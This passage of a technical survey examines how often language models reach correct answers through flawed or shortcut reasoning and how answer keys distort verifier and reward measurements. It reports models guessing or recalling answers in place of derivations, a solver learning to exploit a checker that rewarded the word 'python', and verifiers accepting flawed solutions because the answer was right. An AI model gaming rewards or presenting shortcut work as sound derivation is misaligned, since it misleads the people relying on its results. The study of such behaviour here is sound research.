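The most recent large measurement comes from *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, released in August 2026. Ren and colleagues call a solution a hack if its answer is correct but, at an essential step, it replaces the reasoning the problem targets with a shortcut outside the methods experts accept for that problem. Typical examples are numerical search, guessing a formula, and recalling an answer and then checking that it fits.

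A panel of language models flagged hacks without seeing the answer key. Its instructions had been adjusted on solutions that experts had labelled. The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to contest problems, and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. These percentages cover all solutions, including those with wrong answers, so they measure how often models take shortcuts. They can't be compared directly with the *ProcessBench* shares, which cover only correct answers.

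The comparable figure is the hacked share of correct answers. On the contest problems and Humanity's Last Exam together, it ranged from 8.2% to 44.1% across eleven models. Ren and colleagues use it to compute derivation-adjusted accuracy, the share of all solutions that are both correct and free of hacking:

derivation-adjusted accuracy = accuracy × (1 − hacked share of correct answers)

For GPT-5.5, this is 48.1% × (1 − 0.210), or 38.0%.

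| Model | Accuracy | Hacked share of correct answers | Derivation-adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 17.8% | 37.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

The adjustment changes the ranking of the eleven models. GPT-5.5 falls from first place to third, and Gemini rises from fifth to second. A buyer who wants sound derivations would choose a different model than a buyer who wants only correct answers.

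Ren and colleagues treat the figures as lower bounds because the panel's missed hacks outnumbered its false positives on the expert-labelled solutions. The reverse could be true where hacks are rare.

They also tested whether models could have derived the answers they reached by shortcuts. They gave three models a few hundred difficult problems each, with added instructions that discouraged shortcuts and allowed the model to decline. The strictest version cut accuracy from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of the time. Derivation-adjusted accuracy fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%, which suggests that much of the lost accuracy had depended on shortcuts. But 3.4 of the 8.2 lost points came from solutions the panel would have accepted as clean, so the strict instructions also suppressed sound work. A milder version, which allowed exhaustive search where it was the proper method, suppressed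 almost no sound work. Accuracy fell to 39.8%, while derivation-adjusted accuracy rose slightly to 35.1%.

### Why the shares differ

As problems get harder, guesses can make up a larger share of a model's correct answers, because the model finds fewer sound solutions but still sometimes guesses right. Suppose a model derives the answers to 80 of 100 easy problems and guesses on the other 20, with a 10% chance of being right each time. On average, two guesses are correct, so 2 of its 82 correct answers, or 2.4%, are guesses. If it can derive only 10 of 100 hard answers and guesses on the other 90 with the same chance of success, 9 of its 19 correct answers, or 47%, are guesses.

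The form of the answer may affect how well guessing works. Ren and colleagues found hacks in 16% of solutions on PHYBench, a difficult physics benchmark, but in 42% on the mathematics questions of Humanity's Last Exam. They suggest this is because whole numbers are easier to search for and check than the symbolic formulas that physics problems often require, though they don't claim to have shown it.

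Differences between models do not closely follow size or accuracy. Wang and colleagues found a lower flawed share for a specialised mathematics model of 1.5 billion parameters than for Llama-3.1-70B, which skipped more steps and made more logical errors. Ren and colleagues found the highest hacked shares of correct answers in the two weakest models, but among the others, hacked share was only loosely related to accuracy. GPT-5.2 was right on 19.6% of the problems, yet its hacked share was 19.0%, slightly below that of GPT-5.5. Newer versions usually took fewer shortcuts. On a common set of problems, the hack rate for all solutions fell from 50.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 20.4% for Opus 4.7, then rose to 35.2% for Opus 4.8.

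How a study defines flawed reasoning can affect the measured rate more than the difficulty of the problems or the choice of model. In *ProcessBench*, experts found errors in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions that reached correct answers. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports flawed reasoning behind 44–63% of correct GSM8K answers from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, counting reasoning as flawed if it scores below 0.8 on a quality scale. The *ProcessBench* sample includes models of similar size from some of the same families, so weaker models alone are unlikely to explain the gap.

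Estimates of how often correct answers rest on flawed reasoning vary with the definition used. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) scores a solution largely by how many steps of a standard solution it covers, and finds low scores for 66 of 996 correct answers (6.6%). A valid but unusual solution could also score low. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), Claude judged the reasoning flawed in 26.28% of correct responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Ding and colleagues, also using a language model as judge, found flawed reasoning in 20–40% of correct responses from three models. The share stayed near 30% throughout one training run, even as accuracy improved.

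The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026). Gemini 2.5 Pro compared models' solutions to MATH-500 problems with reference solutions and very rarely found that the answer and the reasoning differed in correctness. The paper's explanation is that mathematical problems have so many possible answers that invalid reasoning seldom produces the right one. This is plausible for moderately hard problems and consistent with the low shares on easy sets. It applies less to verdicts, which have only two possible values, so a verifier with no understanding of a solution can still be right half the time.

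### When a shortcut is a legitimate method

One objection is that good mathematicians take shortcuts too, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou accept this. Someone who knows that a graph with an odd-length cycle can't be coloured with two colours may answer as soon as they see such a cycle, and the answer is fully justified. Annotators who penalised every departure from the expected solution would mark down insightful answers like this one.

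Ren and colleagues meet the objection with three tests, and a solution must fail all of them to count as a hack:

- **The targeted step.** Did the shortcut replace an essential step that the problem was meant to test? Guessing an incidental intermediate value does not count.
- **The targeted ability.** Did the method avoid the reasoning that the problem calls for? A method is not a hack merely because it differs from the reference solution.
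- **Support for the answer.** Does the reasoning establish the answer, or does it show only that a candidate fits some of the conditions?

The same technique can therefore be sound in one solution and a hack in another. In one chemistry problem, a model identifying a metal salt first derived an equation from the data, then tried iron, checked it against every condition and used the equation to rule out the other candidates. In another, a model recalled thallium sulphate from memory and checked that its metal content matched the stated 81%. It never calculated the metal content of thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), which would have ruled them out. Both models tested a candidate and got the right answer, but only the first showed why its answer had to be correct.

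The tests do not settle every case. Ren and colleagues say the search for six primes fails all three because the model only verified that its candidates matched the given product. But a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so if the model tested each candidate for primality, six primes with the right product must be the answer. The search seems to have established the result, even though it avoided the intended method.

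This affects which reference standard to use. A benchmark that claims to measure a particular skill has reason to reject the search, but a verifier that judges whether the solution is valid should accept it. A researcher who treated the hack label as the truth would wrongly count the verifier's verdict as a mistake. Rates scored against the reasoning should depend mainly on whether the reasoning supports the answer.

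### How ProcessBench scores a verifier

*ProcessBench* gives a verifier a problem and a solution divided into numbered steps. The verifier must return the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is right, rather than just "correct" or "incorrect". Zheng and colleagues chose the earliest error because later steps are hard to judge. If a solution finds *x* = 2 where it should have found *x* = 3, the algebra that follows may be valid even though it uses the wrong value.

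Each problem set yields two accuracies. The verifier is correct on a solution with an error only if it names the step that the experts chose, and on a solution without one only if it returns −1. The headline score, again called F1, is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies. It resembles the F1 of Xu and colleagues, but the verifier gets no credit for recognising that a solution is wrong unless it also names the right step. Suppose a verifier reports an error in 80 of 100 flawed solutions and names the right step in 60. Its error recall would ordinarily be 80%, but its *ProcessBench* accuracy on those solutions would be 60%.

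Scoring the reasoning also changes which solutions count as correct. Scored by final answer alone, the Omni-MATH sample would have 500 correct solutions and 500 wrong ones. *ProcessBench* counts 259 of those 500 correct solutions as errors because their reasoning is flawed, which leaves 241 correct solutions and 759 with errors. A verifier that only compared final answers with the answer key would accept all 259, and scoring by final answer would count those verdicts as right.

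A verifier that must also locate the error is less likely to give a correct verdict by luck. Ding and colleagues observed that a model can often guess whether a solution contains an error without finding it, so they trained their verifier with a penalty that grows with the distance between the step it picks and the true location of the error. The penalty applies only when the verifier has correctly recognised a flawed-correct answer.

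A high *ProcessBench* score does not necessarily mean that a verifier is good at catching flawed reasoning behind correct answers, because most of the flawed solutions also have wrong final answers. The share is 84% on MATH and about two thirds even on Omni-MATH. Ding and colleagues built a separate test using only the solutions with correct final answers. Many models caught most of the flawed solutions but also rejected many sound ones, often for minor issues such as an unsimplified fraction.

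A verifier can identify the faulty step in a proof without understanding the error. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), which tests models on advanced proofs, therefore compares both the step a verifier names and the reason it gives with a reference assessment. If the verifier rightly rejects a proof but its objections are mostly mistaken, the benchmark counts its assessment as a weak match.

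## How correct answers with flawed reasoning distort the rates

How far answer-scored and reasoning-scored rates diverge depends on how many correct answers have flawed reasoning and how often the verifier accepts them.

### The rates under each standard

Let *a* be solver accuracy and *f* the share of correct answers whose reasoning is flawed. The verifier accepts different shares of correct answers with sound reasoning, correct answers with flawed reasoning, and incorrect answers.

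| Group | Share of all answers | Share the verifier accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, sound reasoning | *a*(1 − *f*) | *t* |
| Correct answer, flawed reasoning | *af* | *u* |
| Wrong answer | 1 − *a* | *w* |

Assume for now that a wrong answer never has sound reasoning. Let *A* be the share of all answers that the verifier accepts, so *A* = *a*(1 − *f*)*t* + *afu* + (1 − *a*)*w*. In the right-hand column below, only sound solutions count as correct.

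| Rate | Answer-scored | Reasoning-scored |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-answer recall | (1 − *f*)*t* + *fu* | *t* |
| False acceptance rate | *w* | (*afu* + (1 − *a*)*w*) / (*af* + 1 − *a*) |
| Correct precision | (*a*(1 − *f*)*t* + *afu*) / *A* | *a*(1 − *f*)*t* / *A* |
| Accuracy | *a*(1 − *f*)*t* + *afu* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*) | *a*(1 − *f*)*t* + *af*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*) |

The two accuracies differ only in the middle term, so answer-scored accuracy exceeds reasoning-scored accuracy by *af*(2*u* − 1). The difference is positive if the verifier accepts more than half of the flawed-correct answers and negative if it accepts fewer than half. Its size is at most *af*. For a solver that is right 60% of the time, that limit is about 2 percentage points at the flawed share Zheng and colleagues found on GSM8K and 31 points at the share they found on Omni-MATH.

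The other rates do not all shift in the same direction. Answer-scored precision is higher than reasoning-scored precision by *afu*/*A*, so it can only overstate the verifier's performance. Answer-scored recall differs from reasoning-scored recall by *f*(*u* − *t*), so it is too low for any verifier that accepts flawed-correct answers less often than sound ones. The reasoning-scored false acceptance rate is a weighted average of *u* and *w*, so it is higher than the answer-scored rate whenever *u* is above *w*.

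The assumption that a wrong final answer comes from a faulty step fails most often because a correct answer has been marked wrong. *Checking the Checkers* cites an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct, mostly rejected because of differences in language, format or notation. The answer key can also be wrong. Exceptions are rare when marking is careful: experts working with Zheng and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of solutions with wrong final answers had no faulty step, and these were mostly for Olympiad-level problems. *ProcessBench* excludes these solutions, so its data always satisfy the assumption.

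Many wrong answers start with good reasoning. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* found that a substantial fraction of failed attempts were on a path that could still lead to the right answer. This doesn't violate the assumption, which is about whether the whole solution is valid. If a share *s* of wrong answers have entirely sound reasoning, and the verifier accepts a share *v* of those, the accuracy difference becomes *af*(2*u* − 1) − (1 − *a*)*s*(2*v* − 1). With *s* at 1% and solver accuracy at 60%, the extra term is at most 0.4 percentage points.

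### Two verifiers that change places

Of the same 1,000 answers as before, 600 are correct and 400 are wrong. Suppose 180 of the correct ones have flawed reasoning. Verifier K solves each problem again and accepts an answer that matches its own. It ignores the reasoning, so it accepts correct answers at the same rate whether their reasoning is sound or flawed. Verifier S reads the argument and rejects most solutions with flawed reasoning.

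| | Sound (420) | Flawed-correct (180) | Wrong (400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| K accepts | 399 | 171 | 40 |
| S accepts | 399 | 36 | 40 |

K's 570 accepted correct answers and 40 accepted wrong ones are the counts from the original worked table.

| Rate | K, answer-scored | S, answer-scored | K, reasoning-scored | S, reasoning-scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.0% | 79.5% | 76.8% | 90.3% |
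| Correct-answer recall | 95.0% | 72.5% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Error recall | 90.0% | 90.0% | 63.6% | 86.9% |
| Correct precision | 93.4% | 91.6% | 65.4% | 84.0% |
| Youden's J | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.82 |

K is 13.5 points more accurate than S when verdicts are scored against the answer key, and 13.5 points less accurate when they are scored by the reasoning. The margins are equal because the verifiers differ only on 135 flawed-correct answers, which K accepts and S rejects. K is right on all 135 under the first standard, and S is right on all 135 under the second. If K were also more accurate on the other answers, the ranking would still reverse as long as K's advantage there was smaller than *af* times the difference between the two values of *u*.

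Answer-scored error recall is computed only from wrong answers, so it is 90% for both verifiers and shows no difference in how well they catch mistakes. Answer-scored precision differs by less than two points. But anyone who reused the reasoning in the accepted solutions would find it unsound in 211 of the 610 that K accepted and 76 of the 475 that S accepted.

The bias also makes S look worse on harder problems even if its behaviour stays the same. With *t* at 95% and *u* at 20%, its answer-scored recall is 92.4% when the flawed share is 3.5%, as on GSM8K, and 56.2% when the share is 51.8%, as on Omni-MATH. K's recall is 95% on both. Foody (2023) describes the general problem in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*. Recall, specificity (the medical term for error recall here) and J depend on how common each class is if the reference standard contains errors,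 but not if it is perfect.

### What the answer-scored table leaves open

An answer-scored table provides three independent quantities: solver accuracy, the false acceptance rate *w*, and correct-answer recall. The three unknowns *f*, *t* and *u* appear only in the recall, as the weighted average (1 − *f*)*t* + *fu*. Collecting more answers makes the estimate of this average more precise but can't determine *f*, *t* and *u* separately.

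Even when *f* is known, a verifier's reasoning-scored accuracy can remain uncertain. S accepted 435 of the 600 correct answers. If 180 of the 600 have flawed reasoning, S could have accepted all 420 sound solutions and 15 flawed ones, or 255 sound solutions and all 180 flawed ones. Its reasoning-scored accuracy could be anywhere from 61.5% to 94.5%. K's range is much narrower, from 75.0% to 81.0%, because it rejected only 30 correct answers and so must have accepted at least 150 of the flawed ones. When many correct answers are known to have flawed reasoning, near-perfect recall against the key is evidence that a verifier accepts bad reasoning.

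An audit can separate *t* from *u*. Suppose an expert who hasn't seen the verdicts reads a random 200 of the 600 correct answers and finds flawed reasoning in 60. The verifier's acceptance rate on those 60 estimates *u*, and its rate on the other 140 estimates *t*. If S accepted 12 of the 60, the estimate of *u* is 20%, with a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 60), or about ten points. The margin on *t* is under four points, and both margins are easily small enough to tell S from K. The expert needs to read only a few wrong answers, to check that their reasoning is unsound.

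The audit requires more reading when flawed-correct answers are rare. If 3.5% of correct answers are flawed, a sample of 200 correct answers would contain about seven flawed ones, and the margin on *u* would be around 30 points. Finding 60 flawed ones would take about 1,700 readings. However, *u* hardly affects overall accuracy on such an easy set, so the extra reading is seldom worthwhile.

These margins also assume that the audited answers are independent, but several answers to the same problem are not. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports an audit of 2,821 programs that had passed a faulty set of tests but failed a stricter one, of which 47.57% were really wrong. The margin would be about two points if the programs were independent, but the interval runs from 36.4% to 60.5% because programs written for the same task tend to be right or wrong together. An auditor with limited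 time therefore does better to read one answer to each of many problems.

Reading only the correct answers that the verifier rejected, where the verdict and the key disagree, saves effort but overstates accuracy because it misses the flawed answers that both accept. An auditor using this method would find 9 justified rejections by K and 144 by S. After crediting them, the auditor would give both verifiers an accuracy of 93.9%, although the true reasoning-scored figures are 76.8% and 90.3%, respectively.

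Medical laboratories also face the temptation to correct scores after rechecking only the disagreements. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, an evaluation of a test for respiratory infections, used a third test on the 86 results where the new test and the existing one disagreed. The third test agreed with the new one in 55 cases. The researchers still left the original scores unchanged, partly because they had not retested any results where the first two tests agreed.

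### The same problem in medical testing

Medical researchers call this the problem of the imperfect reference standard. It arises when they can evaluate a new test for a disease only by comparing it with an older test that makes mistakes. Here the verdict is the new test, sound reasoning is the condition it should detect, and the answer key is the older test. The key passes all 420 sound solutions, so its sensitivity (the medical term for recall) is 100%. It fails only 400 of the 580 unsound ones, so its specificity is 69%.

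Blood culture, the usual standard for typhoid, errs in the opposite direction, missing about half of all infections but almost never giving a false positive. In *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, Storey, Huang and colleagues (2015) calculated how this would affect the measured accuracy of a hypothetical new test that detects 80% of infections and correctly gives a negative result for 90% of uninfected patients, when 20% of patients are infected.

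| Errors of the new test | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to those of blood culture | 80.0% | 82.2% |
| Shared with blood culture to some extent (correlation of 0.4 among infected patients) | 96.0% | 84.0% |

If the test's errors are unrelated to the culture's, infections that the test detects but the culture missed are counted as false alarms. If the test tends to miss the same patients as the culture, its sensitivity appears 16 points higher than it is. S resembles the test in the first case, and K resembles the test in the second because K and the key both depend only on the final answer.

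Good tests do get underrated in practice. Laboratories have long relied on culture to detect *Campylobacter*, a bacterium that causes gut infections. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy* estimated the accuracy of five tests from 623 patient samples without treating any of them as perfect. Two of the newer tests had sensitivities of 98.5% and 97.2%. Scoring against culture would have understated the sensitivity and specificity of every newer test.

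Statisticians have corrections for this bias, but the common ones require that the test and the standard make unrelated errors. For a verifier, this means accepting flawed-correct answers exactly as often as wrong ones (*u* = *w*). *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) describes one such method, by Staquet and colleagues. When *u* and *w* differ, this method can give the wrong recall. With *w* at 10%, it attributes 18 of the accepted correct answers to the flawed group and the rest to the sound group. For S, that leaves 417 acceptances among 420 sound solutions, a recall of 99.3% compared with the true 95%. For K, it leaves 552 acceptances among 420 sound solutions, an impossible recall of 131%.

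In simulations, Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found that the method worked well when errors were unrelated and failed when they were substantially correlated. A researcher who gets an impossible result can tell that something is wrong, but if fewer answers had flawed reasoning or the verifier were less extreme, the corrected figure could look reasonable and still be wrong.

Menten and Lesaffre (2015) point out in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* that an imperfect standard can also bias comparisons between two tests. The comparison of K with S is biased because K shares the key's errors far more often than S does. Comparing two verifiers that both solve the problem again is safer, since the key inflates their measured accuracy to a similar degree.

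The closest medical parallel to verdicts may be AI systems that look for bone disease around the roots of teeth. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review from October 2026, found that 33 of 44 studies scored the system against a human reading of the same image. If a lesion doesn't show on the X-ray, the system and the human both miss it, and the study counts their agreement as success. One commercial product had a sensitivity of 92.3% in a study that compared it with human readings of the same X-rays and 47.9% in a study that compared it with three-dimensional scans, though the studies also differed in other ways. The review concludes that readers can't tell even the direction of the bias from a published table. One remedy it suggests is to check a subsample against an independent standard, which for verdicts means auditing correct answers.

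Some statistical models estimate accuracy without a trusted standard by treating the truth as unobserved and comparing several tests, but these models need assumptions too. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* discusses a case in which researchers use one test twice and a reference test once. The three results can combine in only eight ways, which is too few to estimate every error rate and every dependence between the tests, so the researchers must fix some of these by assumption.

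### Estimating a share from imperfect verdicts

The Rogan–Gladen correction, from 1978, addresses a related question, namely how many people in a population have a disease when the test for it makes errors. In terms of verdicts, it estimates the share of good answers from the share that the verifier accepts:

share of good answers = (acceptance rate + error recall − 1) / (correct-answer recall + error recall − 1)

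The denominator is Youden's J. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the formula to language models that grade answers and estimates both recalls from cases whose true labels are known.

Those labels determine what counts as "good". K accepts 61% of all answers. With its answer-scored rates, the formula gives (0.61 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.85, or 60%, which is solver accuracy. With its reasoning-scored rates, the formula gives (0.61 + 0.636 − 1) / 0.586, or 42%, which is the share of sound solutions. Both results are right, but a researcher who took 60% as the share of sound solutions would overestimate it by 18 points.

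The correction also requires the recalls to stay the same on the new questions, but they can change when the flawed share does. Suppose a researcher measures S's answer-scored recall at 72.5% on problems where 30% of correct answers are flawed, then applies the correction to easier problems where the flawed share is 3.5%. If solver accuracy is again 60%, S accepts 59.4% of the answers, and the formula estimates solver accuracy at 79%. The estimate is too high because S has fewer flawed-correct answers to reject, even though it treats each kind of answer as before.

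Even with suitable calibration data, the corrected figure can be very uncertain. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, applied the correction to a survey of pregnant women in East Africa in which 5.3% of rapid HIV tests were positive. The correction lowered the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. Most of that uncertainty arose because specificity was estimated from only 32 people. A small J increases the uncertainty further because the formula divides by J (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) found that 48 labelled cases in each of two conditions were too few for a precise corrected result.

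### When the labels become a training reward

When the same labels serve as a reward, the bias affects what a model learns as well as how well it scores. *Checking the Checkers* gives a simple model in which the checker rewards a bad response with probability ρ⁺ and fails to reward a good one with probability ρ⁻. The average reward is then ρ⁺ for a bad response and 1 − ρ⁻ for a good one. Common training methods compare each response with others to the same question, so learning depends on the difference between these averages, 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, which is again Youden's J. If J is positive, the model still learns to favor good responses, but more slowly. If J is zero, learning has no consistent direction, and if J is negative, the model learns to favor bad responses.

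Suppose the designer wants sound reasoning and uses the answer key as the checker. In the example, the key passes every sound solution but also 180 of the 580 unsound ones, so ρ⁺ is 31% and J is 0.69. If solver accuracy rose to 90% while the flawed share of correct answers stayed at 30%, 270 of 370 unsound solutions would have correct answers and J would fall to 0.27. The key therefore discourages unsound reasoning less as the solver becomes more accurate. This pattern is realistic, since the flawed share stayed near 30% as accuracy rose in the training run that Ding and colleagues followed.

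In the model, the checker's errors are random, but a solver can learn to produce a flaw that is reliably rewarded. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which the checker wrongly rewarded responses because of the word "python", and the solver's real success rate fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When an error of this type produced a reward only half the time, the solver did not learn to exploit it. Guessing resembles the less reliable error, because a guess is rewarded only if it happens to be right. Training is therefore most likely to favour guesses on problems where the solver's derivations succeed even less often.

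Correct answers with flawed reasoning affect a reward for verdicts more directly. If a verdict earns +1 for agreeing with the key and −1 for disagreeing, as in S²R, K earns 0.86 on average and S earns 0.59. With labels based on the reasoning, K would earn 0.54 and S would earn 0.81. Training on the key therefore rewards S for becoming more like K.

The strength of this pressure depends on what the verifier can tell. If it can recognise flawed reasoning but has no other way to judge the answer, it does best to reject every flawed solution, because 400 of the 580 unsound solutions have wrong answers. Accepting them would be better only if correct answers with flawed reasoning outnumbered wrong answers. When 30% of correct answers have flawed reasoning, that requires a solver accuracy above 77%. Chen and colleagues rule this out by using equal numbers of correct and wrong answers in each batch,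 so that correct answers with flawed reasoning can't outnumber wrong ones. This balancing doesn't help once a verifier can work out the answer for itself, because it then gets more reward by ignoring the flaw.

Ding and colleagues changed the solver's reward instead. In their full method, a sound solution earns +1, a correct answer with flawed reasoning (flawed-correct) earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −1. While most attempts fail, 0 is above the group's average, so training encourages flawed-correct answers. Once most attempts succeed, 0 is below the average and training discourages them. A separate model with 4 billion parameters detects the flaws, because the larger model they used in their preliminary trial was too slow. The method lowered the flawed share and raised accuracy on two mathematics competitions and a set of science questions. However, the reward now depends on the detector,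 so a sound solution earns less if the detector wrongly flags it.

Rewarding false positives does not always harm the solver. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, a model trained with faulty software tests collected 8.37 points more reward than one trained with stricter tests. The extra reward came from programs the model would have written anyway, and training did not make it write more of them. *Checking the Checkers* lists this experiment as one where accuracy on new problems was unaffected. However, the faults in those tests varied from task to task, so the model had little to learn from them. Habits such as guessing or skipping a derivation, by contrast, can earn a reward on many different problems.

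## Whether verdicts respond to the reasoning or only to the answer

An answer key overstates a verifier's accuracy if the verifier accepts more than half of the correct answers that were reached by flawed reasoning, and understates it if the verifier accepts fewer than half. Two studies from 2026 measured how often current models accept such answers, one using flaws that the researchers planted and the other using mistakes that models made on their own.

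### Flaws planted in correct solutions

*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) introduces VAIR (Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning), a dataset of 1,001 flawed solutions that still end in the right answer. The researchers took school and competition problems with sound solutions and spoiled the solutions in four ways, each supplying about a quarter of the set. They deleted from the question a fact that the solution relies on, put the steps in random order, removed an essential step, or had Gemini 3 Flash write a circular solution that asserts the answer in academic language.

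In two control sets of 861 solutions each, sound reasoning comes with right answers and flawed reasoning with wrong answers. A grader can do well on these sets by solving each problem and comparing answers, but that approach fails on VAIR.

Nine reasoning models and 195 people graded solutions from 0 to 3, using the same scoring guide and six worked examples. Only a 3 counted as accepting the solution. Both groups also solved original problems.

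| Task | Nine models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem | at least 94.7% | 80.8% |
| Accepting sound solutions | 90.5–96.6% | 83.1% |
| Rejecting flawed solutions with wrong answers | 97.4–99.9% | 80.3% |
| Rejecting flawed solutions with right answers (VAIR) | 25.2–83.4% | 74.5% |

OpenAI's o1 had the lowest VAIR score, 25.2%, followed by GPT 5 with 51.6% and DeepSeek R1 with 53.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 78.9% and Claude Fable 5 reached 83.4%. None of the models ignored the reasoning entirely. Even o1 accepted fewer of the flawed solutions (74.8%) than of the sound ones (at least 90.5%). It was the only model that accepted more than half of the flawed solutions, so on this mix of flaws, scoring verdicts against an answer key would overstate o1's accuracy and understate that of the other eight.

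Detection varied widely by type of flaw. Models caught most circular arguments, many struggled with shuffled steps, and all did poorly when a step was missing. The worked examples include a shuffled solution and one that relies on a fact missing from the question. None has a deleted step, although the scoring guide lists logical leaps as errors. People were also close to chance on missing steps. Some of these failures may therefore reflect a different standard for how much detail a solution needs.

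The people were given easier items, 240 in total, based on grade-school problems. Each person solved three problems and graded nine solutions. Sun and colleagues emphasise that people were only 6.3 points worse at grading VAIR solutions than at solving problems, a much smaller gap than the models showed. The gap is small partly because people solved fewer problems correctly than the models did. People had a Youden's J of 0.58 at telling sound solutions from flawed ones with the same answer, compared with at most 0.48 for GPT 5 and at least 0.74 for Claude Fable 5.

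Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the wrong-answer controls, so the models might have recognised its style instead of finding the errors. Sun and colleagues had it write 240 new wrong solutions in the style of the originals. Four of the five models they retested still caught at least 93% of them, and Claude Opus 4.7 caught 88.75%. Style therefore explains little of the gap. But the controls contain ordinary mistakes, such as slips in arithmetic, while many VAIR solutions contain only true statements in the wrong order or with one left out, so comparing the two sets can't show how much of the gap is due to the answer and how much to the kind of flaw.

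### How models reach their verdicts

In case studies, Zhou and colleagues also found that verifiers tend to solve the problem again, and they used a language model to look for the effects of this on a larger scale. On hard problems, 39.1% of the verdicts that wrongly rejected a correct answer contained a mistake in the verifier's own solution. A verifier that works this way will reject sound solutions when it can't solve the problem, and when it can, it will accept solutions that reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning. All nine models can solve the VAIR problems.

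Sun and colleagues propose that models have an answer confirmation bias, meaning that a right answer makes them judge the reasoning behind it too favourably. They used another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, to classify what the graders wrote before giving a grade. On VAIR, the graders often solved the problem first, then either missed the flaw or noticed something odd and made up a justification for it. These justifications largely disappeared when the answer was wrong.

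In one problem, a cyclist makes two stops on a 60-mile trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. The task is to find the distance between the stops. The flawed solution calculates that 40 miles remained after the first stop, then gives the correct answer, 25, without subtracting the 15. DeepSeek R1 detected that the solution never mentions the 15 miles but classified the omission as minor, on the assumption that the student must have used the figure "internally".

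The classification is only a rough guide to how common this is. In 100 cases that the researchers also labelled by hand, Haiku's labels matched theirs 73% of the time on whether the grader had solved the problem first, and 75% of the time on how it had treated the flaw. Haiku labelled 47 graders as solving first, compared with 38 in the researchers' labels. Its instructions also described solving first as a method that glosses over the student's steps, which partly assumes the conclusion. For some commercial models, Haiku had only a summary of the reasoning to classify. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its verdict, so they also examined the models' internal activity.

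### Probes and patching

This part of the study used four models with public weights, GPT-oss-20B and three sizes of Qwen3. For each token, a model computes lists of numbers, called activations, in a series of layers. Sun and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the activations whether a solution's reasoning was valid. They trained it on sound solutions that the model had accepted and flawed ones that it had rejected.

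In GPT-oss-20B, the probe was right on about 89% of new examples of these two kinds, but on less than half of the flawed solutions that the model had accepted. Adding such solutions to the training data raised the probe's accuracy on them only to about chance. Further probes tracked the model while it wrote its evaluation. When the model went on to accept a flawed solution, the estimated probability that it represented the solution as valid rose from about 0.5 at the start of the evaluation to more than 0.8 just before the verdict.

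Sun and colleagues conclude that right answers corrupt the model's representation of the reasoning. The probes alone can't establish this, because every solution in the comparison had a right answer. The probes were also trained on examples where the model's verdict was correct, so they could have learned to predict the verdict instead of the validity of the reasoning. The results are still evidence against the idea that the models had clearly recognised the flaws in the reasoning and accepted the solutions anyway.

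To test whether the answer causes the verdict, the researchers copied flawed solutions that a model had accepted and added one to the final answer in each copy. They ran the model on each copy, saved its activations at the position of the answer, and inserted them into a run on the original. This technique, causal patching, makes the model process the answer as if it were wrong while the text stays the same. The table shows how often the verdict changed.

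| Model | Answer changed in the text | Activations patched in all layers | Activations patched in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

A right answer was therefore a cause of acceptance in more than half of these cases, but it may not have kept the verifier from noticing the flaw. Raising the answer by one introduces a new error, because the last step no longer leads to the stated result. A verifier that had checked every step and missed the planted flaw would also reject the altered solution. After patching, Haiku classified many more evaluations as clearly spotting the flaw. This supports the view that the right answer had kept the verifier from noticing it, though Haiku may also have counted objections to the new answer.

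### Telling the verifier the right answer

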